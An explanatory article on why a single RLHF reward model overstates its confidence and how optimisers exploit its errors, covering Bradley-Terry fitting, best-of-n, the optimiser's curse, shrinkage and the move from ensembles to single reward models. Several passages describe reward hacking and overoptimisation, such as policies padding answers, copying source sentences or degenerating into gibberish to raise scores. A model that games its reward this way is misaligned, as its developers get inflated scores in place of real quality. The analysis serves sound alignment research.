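# Why a single trained reward model overstates what it knows, and how optimisers exploit this

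## Reward models, optimisers and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a function trained to score outputs in place of a human judge. Developers of large language models use them because people cannot grade every response that a training run produces, and nobody has managed to write down a rule for what makes an answer helpful or tactful. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a function to them, and then search for responses that the function scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

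*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes three stages of training. Developers first take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to the choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model. Comparisons are useful because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that the information might be out of date, and the rater preferred that answer. The reward model's training data record only which answer the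 rater preferred, not a score for either answer or the reason for the choice.

### From comparisons to a score

To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of y. The Bradley-Terry model is

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

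The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a score gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%.

Fitting then proceeds by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters θ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the winner and y⁻ for the loser of each of n comparisons, that amounts to minimising the loss

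L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)).

A pair the model ranks correctly by 4.6 points adds about 0.01 to the sum, a tie adds 0.69, and a pair it ranks wrongly by 4.6 points adds 4.6. Liu and colleagues observe that minimising this sum is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses when the score is a weighted sum of features. In practice the function is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training returns a point estimate, which is the one best-fitting function, and keeps no record of the other functions that fit the same choices about as well.

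However many comparisons the data contains, it cannot determine the absolute level of the scores for a prompt. Adding a constant b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 7 on one prompt need not indicate a better answer than a 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". This particular ambiguity does no harm in optimisation, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

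### Two ways to use the score

The policy is the system being optimised, here a language model that produces responses. An optimiser is any procedure that searches for high scores. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model's parameters. Increasing n raises the score but also makes the outputs less typical of the starting policy.

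Researchers measure that movement with the KL divergence. For each response that the new policy produces, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes it than the old one did, then average. For best-of-n the result is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the starting policy's output that scores no higher than a given response. For a single random sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, the probability that u falls below t is tⁿ, so the new policy makes a response at level u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. For these best samples, log u averages −1/n, so log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) averages log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

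Earlier papers gave this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, because the derivation assumes that the same response is never drawn twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can do no more than always return the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The correction is usually small for a model that writes long responses. If no response has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

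Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the policy itself. Developers train it to maximise

(average score) − β · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy),

where β sets the price of moving away. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: without it the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that the starting policy produces equally often, with a score gap of 4.6. At β = 1 the optimised policy produces the higher-scoring one about 100 times as often, and at β = 0.5 about 10,000 times as often. As β approaches zero, only the highest scorer survives.

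The KL penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so it penalises a shift towards a response equally whether that response's score rests on thousands of comparisons or is a fluke. This is one reason to expect the penalty to give only partial protection. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the KL penalty alone does not fully prevent policies from exploiting the reward model's errors.

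Such errors become more likely as training changes the policy. Responses similar to the reward model's training data are in-distribution, but the model has to extrapolate to score those that are out-of-distribution. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a policy in training gradually generates responses that differ from the reward model's training data, which can make the scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit. Best-of-n produces a milder version of this shift, since the starting policy could have written each candidate. But if one response in a thousand has some odd feature, and the reward model scores such responses above all others, best-of-1,000 will return one of them 63% of the time. A handful of labelled examples may have been enough to get the average score right, but they are far too few to justify selecting these rare responses.

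### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcomes themselves. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the distinction with two questions: will this coin land heads or tails, and does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

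In preference data, aleatoric uncertainty is largely disagreement between raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed substantially about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. One prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and raters differed over how much detail they wanted. Asking more people would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

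Epistemic uncertainty arises, for example, when all the labelled comparisons involve short answers and the policy starts to write long ones full of references. Raters might agree unanimously about the long answers, but they haven't been asked to compare any.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what developers record. Zhang and colleagues found that over 75% of the disagreements between annotators reflected things such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so a model given the annotator's identity could predict some of them. If the model receives only the prompt and the two responses, that variation is irreducible.

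The mathematics of the split starts from a posterior, a probability distribution over the functions that remain plausible after seeing the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard decomposition:

total uncertainty = I(Y; θ) + average of H(Y | θ).

Here Y is the rater's choice and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The average of H(Y | θ) is the aleatoric part, the unpredictability that remains once the function is known. I(Y; θ) is the epistemic part, the amount that learning the right function would remove. If two equally plausible functions both predict 50%, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one predicts 99% and the other 1%, the average prediction is still 50%, but more than nine tenths of the uncertainty is epistemic.

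Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that this depends on where the data comes from. In Young's construction, every training example comes from a region where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in another region. A single example from the second region would reveal the bit, which no amount of data from the first can do. The case is extreme, since real responses share features and a comparison of short answers gives some information about long ones. But further comparisons of the starting policy's responses may still do little to reduce a reward model's uncertainty about the responses that an optimiser will find.

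### Why a 99% preference is not 99% confidence

If a reward model scores y 4.6 points above y′, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 99% probability that a rater will choose y, assuming the gap is correct. The 99% doesn't measure how well the data supports a gap of 4.6, so it is a mistake to read it as the model's confidence in its scores. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's comparison with weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% on almost no data.

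Intervals around the scores show the difference. *RewardUQ* describes models that attach a lower and an upper bound to each score, which give the smallest and largest plausible gap. If each of the two scores is accurate to within 0.3, the gap is between 4.0 and 5.2, and the probability of preferring y is between 98.2% and 99.5%. If each score is accurate only to within 3, the gap is between −1.4 and 10.6, and the probability is between 20% and nearly 100%. A reward model that keeps only the point estimate outputs 99% in both cases.

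Scarce data can push the prediction towards certainty. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once. The thousand comparisons yield a fitted gap close to the true value of 1, and so a prediction of about 73% that option 1 wins. Option 3's single comparison has only one outcome, so the training loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows, and the best fit is an infinite gap with a predicted probability of 100%. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the fitted function ranks it first despite its true score of 0, and anyone who picks the highest score picks it. The example exaggerates the effect, because real reward models do not fit every pair separately, and shared parameters and short training keep their gaps finite. But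 in general, nothing in the loss pulls a rarely tested gap back towards zero.

Research on image and text classifiers supports the same conclusion. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that users often mistake a classifier's output probability for its confidence. They illustrated how a point estimate can assign probability 1 to an input far from the training data, where the plausible functions disagree widely. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common type of network, scaling up almost any input far enough brings the predicted probability of some class close to 100%. The proof does not transfer directly to language reward models because it needs inputs that can grow without bound, and text inputs cannot.

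*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), however, reports that output probabilities do carry some signal about unfamiliar inputs. On one dataset, a familiar input received higher confidence than an unfamiliar one in about 84% of random pairings. But the paper also notes that people can deliberately construct unfamiliar inputs that get high confidence. An optimiser searching for high scores is closer to doing that than to sampling inputs at random.

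The probabilities also don't reliably track disagreement between raters, which is the one thing they are supposed to represent. Zhang and colleagues tested a large Bradley-Terry reward model from the Skywork series. On pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, it gave its preferred response an average probability of 84%. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the average was still 76%.

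These problems matter more when developers treat one fitted function as the truth and search for its maximum than when people only read the scores. Each score is the true value plus some error, so a search for high scores finds both good responses and responses that the function overrates, and developers can't tell them apart from the score alone. If the search goes far enough, it can lead to overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. The question is how much of that failure comes from discarding epistemic uncertainty, which a developer could in principle estimate and act on, and how much comes from errors that every function fitted to the same judgements would share.

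## Why the highest estimate is usually too high: results from 1993 to 2010

The highest score in a search tends to be too high even if the reward model has no bias. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an error that averages zero. The score of a randomly drawn response is then right on average, but a response with a positive error is more likely to score highest. Researchers calculated the size of this effect in reinforcement learning in 1993 and in decision analysis in 2006.

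The winner's curse, known earlier from auctions, is a version of this effect. When several people estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to explain why learning programs kept failing in areas such as robotics and chess. They analysed Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total future reward that the action leads to. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, the program moves its estimate for that action towards

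r + γ · (highest estimated value among the next actions),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a neural network supplies the estimates, each of them contains some error, and the formula uses the highest.

Suppose that m actions are equally good and that their errors are independent and uniform between −e and e. The largest of m random numbers between 0 and 1 averages m/(m + 1). Stretching that range to run from −e to e gives an average overestimate of

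2e · m/(m + 1) − e = e(m − 1)/(m + 1).

With two actions this is a third of e, with five it is two thirds, and with ten it is 82%.

Overestimation is worst when the actions are equally good. If the best action leads the next by more than 2e, it always has the highest estimate, and its error averages zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation to be close to the worst case, because several movements often lead to about equally good positions. They expected games to be far from it, because few moves are good. Best-of-n on an open-ended prompt is probably more like navigation, because a language model can write many answers of nearly the same quality.

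In Q-learning the overestimates also accumulate, because each inflated value enters the target for the step before it. With five actions, e = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, one update adds only 0.06, but over a long path the total approaches 1.27. In Thrun and Schwartz's simulated robot task, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, so no true value could exceed 1. One of their networks often overestimated values by 10 or more. A reward model that scores a whole response once has no such recursion, so only the single-step overestimate applies to best-of-n.

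Thrun and Schwartz listed several possible remedies. One was to bias the estimates downwards where data points are sparse, an idea that researchers in offline reinforcement learning took up about 25 years later.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, found the same effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error from the standard normal distribution. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who trusts it will on average be disappointed by that amount, although every estimate was unbiased. The average disappointment grows to 1.54 with ten options, 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand.

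The general result holds even when the errors are not normal or independent. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is at most the true value of j. So the error on i (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as the error on j. The estimates do not affect which option is truly best, so the error on j averages zero, and the error on i must average at least zero. If there is any chance of picking the wrong option, the error on i averages more than zero.

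Differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they traced the original figures to an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported. When they are two apart, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

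Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, studied 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, mostly to the lowest bidder. The projects cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids, an overrun of 11%. In their model, systematic bias accounted for only about 24% of the overrun, although such overruns are commonly explained by systematic optimism among contractors and planners. The rest came from choosing low bids.

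They also showed how easily an analyst can confuse the two causes. In one simulation, systematic bias caused 44% of the disappointment, but a standard regression on the selected options alone attributed all of it to bias. Someone who audits a reward model only on responses an optimiser selected could make the same mistake and conclude that the model overrates everything, even if its scores for randomly drawn responses are right on average.

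### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt proposed removing the overestimate by splitting the data at random into two halves and estimating the value of every option separately from each. The first set of estimates determines which option to choose, and the second set supplies its value. An option that ranked first because the first half overestimated it is no more likely to be overestimated by the second, so the second estimate is right on average for the chosen option.

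Van Hasselt proved that, on average, this double estimator never exceeds the best available value, and that it falls short exactly when there is some chance of choosing an inferior option. The second half gives a correct value for the option chosen using the first half, so choosing an inferior option lowers the average.

In a roulette simulation, a program can place any of 170 bets of $1, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away without winning or losing anything. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. With a better schedule of learning rates, it still valued them at about $9.60. Double Q-learning came much closer to the true values. Ordinary Q-learning inflated all the bets by almost the same amount, so the errors hardly affected the choice between red and black, but they made every bet look better than walking away.

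In a small grid maze, the value estimates of Q-learning and double Q-learning were about equally far from the truth after 10,000 steps, but double Q-learning found clearly better routes. The size of an overestimate is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does, which depends on whether the errors change the ranking of actions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) extended the method to neural networks that learn Atari games. In two games where the standard algorithm's overestimates were extreme, its scores dropped when the overestimation began, while the double version learned much more stably. The paper also showed that overestimation can occur without randomness in the data. In one experiment, ten actions had the same true value as each other in every state. A separate polynomial was fitted to each action's exact values at a few states,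 with different states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the truth almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sampled point but overshot further between them. Reward models are also flexible functions fitted to scattered points, so they can make epistemic errors of this kind even where raters agree perfectly.

Double estimation has limits as a remedy for reward models. A second reward model could give a fairer estimate of the chosen response's quality, but if the first model still makes the choice, best-of-n returns the same response. In Q-learning, by contrast, the corrected value affects later choices, which is how it improves the policy.

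The method also requires the two sets of errors to be independent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which no policy brings any real gain, yet models fitted to separate samples closely agree on a positive gain. The fitting method penalises large coefficients, which biases all the models in the same way, so splitting the data cannot reveal the bias.

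### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's own remedy was to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior, a distribution describing what values are plausible before seeing the estimate. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and an estimate v has a normal error with variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the average true value given the estimate, or posterior mean, is

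v · σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The fraction is below 1, so the estimate shrinks towards the prior mean, and noisier estimates shrink more.

Suppose two options have true values drawn from a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first has an estimate of 2.0 with an error standard deviation of 2, and the second has an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Their posterior means are 2.0 × 1/5 = 0.4 and 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2, so the second option has the higher posterior mean despite its lower raw estimate.

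Shrinkage can change the decision-maker's choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others. If all the errors had the same size, every estimate would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same, so shrinkage would correct only what the decision-maker expects from the choice.

A correct posterior mean removes the expected disappointment completely. Given the estimates, the true value of each option equals its posterior mean on average. The choice depends only on the estimates, so this also holds for whichever option ranks first, and no further safety margin is needed. An unbiased estimate lacks this property because its errors average out over many attempts to estimate the same option. The decision-maker needs to know about the many options that might have produced the same high estimate, and most of those are worth less than that estimate.

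The guarantee depends on having the right prior and the right error sizes. When Luke Muehlhauser summarised the remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), one reader replied that it was not obvious which prior to use. Mistakes about the error sizes matter as much. If an analyst believes the first option's error standard deviation is 0.5 when it is 2, the estimate of 2.0 shrinks only to 1.6, and the analyst again chooses the wrong option.

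The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this problem part of a broader idea called Goodhart's curse. The name combines the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. If V is what people value and U is a proxy for it, such as a reward model, an optimiser that maximises U will tend to find cases where U is higher than V. This can happen without comparing a list of options, because training a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score, also selects among a vast number of possible policies and favours upward errors. Even if the proxy includes a correction for uncertainty, a powerful enough search will tend to find the cases where the correction is too small.

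### When more search makes the result worse

None of this shows that searching harder does harm. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and does not mean the decision was bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, likewise separates overestimating the winner from regret, the loss from failing to pick the best option. The right correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker wants to reduce.

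Suppose responses have true quality drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds to each an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The shrinkage formula then gives each response an expected true quality of half its score. The best of 10 has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. The best of 1,000 has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3. The gap between score and quality about doubles, but because quality also about doubles, a developer who has the compute to draw more samples should do so.

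Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that this holds more generally. If the errors are Gaussian, independent of quality and of the same typical size for every response, the winner's expected quality never falls as n increases, whatever the distribution of true quality. The result can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, or if their typical size varies between responses.

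A mixed case shows how the second kind of decline happens. Suppose 99% of responses are ordinary. Their true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are odd in a way that the labelled comparisons hardly covered. Their true quality is −2, and their scoring error has a standard deviation of 4. The reward model is unbiased for both groups, and it ranks an odd response below a random ordinary one 68% of the time. The third column below gives the true quality of the response that best-of-n returns.

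| n | Chance that an odd response wins | Average true quality of the winner | Average true quality after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 11% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99% | −2.0 | 3.4 |

At n = 10 the sample usually contains no odd responses. At n = 1,000 it contains about ten. Most of them score badly, but one large positive error is enough to beat the best ordinary response, which scores about 3.6. By n = 10,000 the winner is almost always an odd response, and a random sample from the starting policy would be better. The winning score keeps rising as n grows, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

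Gui and colleagues' general result for Gaussian errors of unequal size is consistent with this. As n grows, the winner's quality approaches the level at which the errors vary most. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations, this decline occurred even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the turn comes for questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers a lower mean μ_w and a larger standard deviation σ_w. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

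n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, that is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it is about 3,000. A modest change in the spread of the reward model's scores for wrong answers can therefore determine whether the problem appears at once or only beyond any practical sample size. The formula is only rough, partly because it ignores how common wrong answers are.

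At least in small searches, real reward models show such declines less often than these examples might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the responses in the top eighth by score were better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. In one, with InternLM2-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than a single random one. But a pool of 32 can't show what would happen at larger n. In the mixed case, for example, a test that stopped at 32 samples would have shown no problem.

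The last column of the table shows the results when the developer knows how large each error is likely to be, but not that odd responses are bad. Every response gets the same prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shrinkage then divides ordinary scores by 1.25 and odd scores by 17. At n = 10,000, the best odd score shrinks from about 8 to 0.5, while the best ordinary score shrinks only from 4.3 to 3.4, so the ordinary response is chosen. The decline disappears, and more search helps at every n.

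*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* reports a similar recovery in a simulation where a trader picks the best time to sell a stock, using forecasts that get noisier further into the future. Once the trader had enough forecasts, choosing the highest was worse than choosing at random. Fitting a range of plausible price curves by Bayes' rule restored steady improvement, even though none of the candidate curves exactly matched the true one. Both calculations require an estimate of how reliable each score is, which a reward model that keeps only a point estimate does not supply.

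## How reward learning went from several fitted models to one, 2017 to 2022

Two papers from 2017 estimated how reliable a learned reward was. One trained several reward models and compared their predictions, and the other computed a posterior over reward functions and used it to plan cautiously. By 2022, the best-known work on language models used a single reward model, which needed less compute and seemed to work well.

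### Asking people where the models disagree

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games without using the tasks' own scores. A person watched pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted reward models to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the sum of the predicted rewards over each clip, while the policy learned to maximise the predicted reward. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function.

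Each task had three reward models, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The samples were drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. Models trained this way should agree where the comparisons determine the reward, but may differ elsewhere.

Christiano and colleagues used this disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to ask people about. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would choose, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how useful each answer was likely to be.

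The policy's reward was the average of the three rescaled predictions, so their disagreement did not affect it. Averaging cancels some of the models' independent errors, but a behaviour the models score at 9, 0 and 0 earns the same reward as one they all score at 3. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption allows for mistakes and caps every predicted preference at 95%, but the cap is the same for familiar and unfamiliar clips.

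The policy's main protection was a steady supply of new comparisons covering its latest behaviour. When the researchers used only comparisons gathered at the start of training, the reward models captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and the same volley repeated endlessly. The labels in this test came from the game's own scoring, so rater error cannot explain the failure. A likelier cause is that early play contains few well-won points, which left little data for estimating the value of winning one.

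### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied rewards that a person writes down. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward does not penalise it. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. The researchers proposed that the robot should instead treat her reward as evidence about what she wants, taking into account the settings she had in mind when she wrote it.

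In their model a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the weights that Alice writes. She is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature total when the robot follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

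P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights that she might have written. The training environment contains no lava, so every path through it has a lava total of zero. The lava weight therefore drops out of both φ̃ and Z(w), and if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior. Alice's reward is informative about grass and targets but not about lava.

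This posterior alone does not make the robot cautious, because maximising the average reward over it is the same as planning with the average weights. If the prior makes every lava weight between −2 and 2 equally likely, the average is 0, so the robot will cross a lava cell to avoid even a short detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled sets of weights from the posterior and chose the path whose lowest reward across the samples was highest. If one sample has a lava weight near −2, the robot will avoid a lava cell even when the detour lowers its reward by almost 2.

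With a correct prior, the posterior mean would prevent disappointment on average, as it did for Smith and Winkler. The prior in this example treats lava as equally likely to be good or bad, which is too optimistic about things a designer has forgotten. Planning for the worst case partly makes up for that, but the paper acknowledges that it would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

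"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, the cautious planner reliably avoided the lava. A second test gave the robot two sensors that had always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read some cells as the target while the other read them as grass. A robot that took its reward function literally went to these cells, while the cautious planner went to a target that both sensors confirmed.

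A harder version of the experiment was closer to modern reward modelling. The robot received 50 noisy readings for each cell instead of a terrain label, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. The cautious planner still mostly avoided lava. Results were worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three known types, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target and the cautious planner had to approximate the classifier's categories with a weighted sum of readings.

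The method would be difficult to extend to neural networks because it assumes linear rewards and a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it solves a planning problem for many candidate weights. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, says that in general the method needs a prior and a way to compute an approximate posterior. Both are hard to provide when the reward function has billions of parameters.

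### Why language-model developers kept one model

Language-model researchers soon dropped the ensemble. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), including Christiano, applied reward learning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained only one reward model and relied instead on the KL penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In a test that used a sentiment classifier in place of human raters, removing the penalty produced gibberish such as "easily easily easily".

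Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting fresh labels and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the resulting policy to one trained with the same number of labels, all on the original language model's output. The preference rate is 64% in their results table but 71% in their introduction. Fresh labels made no clear difference when the task was to continue a story in a given style.

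But the system was hard to run. Labelling, reward modelling and policy training all depended on one another, so a bug in one could break the whole run. By the time the team identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The team therefore recommended working in batches, with each round consisting of collecting labels, training a reward model, freezing it and optimising the policy. They noted that developers could still choose each batch of comparisons by how informative they were likely to be, so batching did not rule out using disagreement to choose them.

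Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected human comparisons in batches for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer affected the reward model, so they trained between three and ten versions with different random seeds and kept the one that performed best on held-out comparisons. The discarded versions could have served as an ensemble. Two models with the same accuracy on held-out data may still score an unusual summary very differently, and keeping only one hides that disagreement.

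The same paper contains early evidence of overoptimisation. The researchers trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and raters compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

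In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. It trained policies with up to 175 billion parameters but used only reward models with 6 billion, because this saved a lot of computing and training one with 175 billion could be unstable. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Because a single reward model could produce such results, there was little immediate pressure to train several.

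Cost was probably the main reason for the move to a single reward model. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run took about $25 of computing and $36 of human labour, so two extra reward models were affordable. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning stage of their 6.7-billion-parameter policy. An ensemble of models that size multiplies the training work and the memory, and every member has to score every response. Reward models are also usually judged by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, which favours one large model. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the reward model's size raised this accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. An ensemble is most useful on responses unlike the held-out data, so held-out accuracy misses most of its benefit.

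Fitting more reward models would not have solved every problem either. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. It copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of those in its summaries of news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, possibly because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. Any reward model that fitted those judgements well would probably have rewarded copying too.

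### The usual practice in 2026

Most published methods still give each response a single score. Liu and colleagues describe using a separately trained reward model as standard, and *RewardUQ* notes that such models normally give only point predictions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, likewise describe current reward models as producing a single number with no sign of whether it is a confident judgement or a guess.

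Pan and colleagues also explain how group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, can make one bad score more damaging. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip and the policy writes four responses. A good short answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so the good answer ends up at −0.15 and the padded one at +1.66, and training makes the good answer less likely because of one unreliable score.

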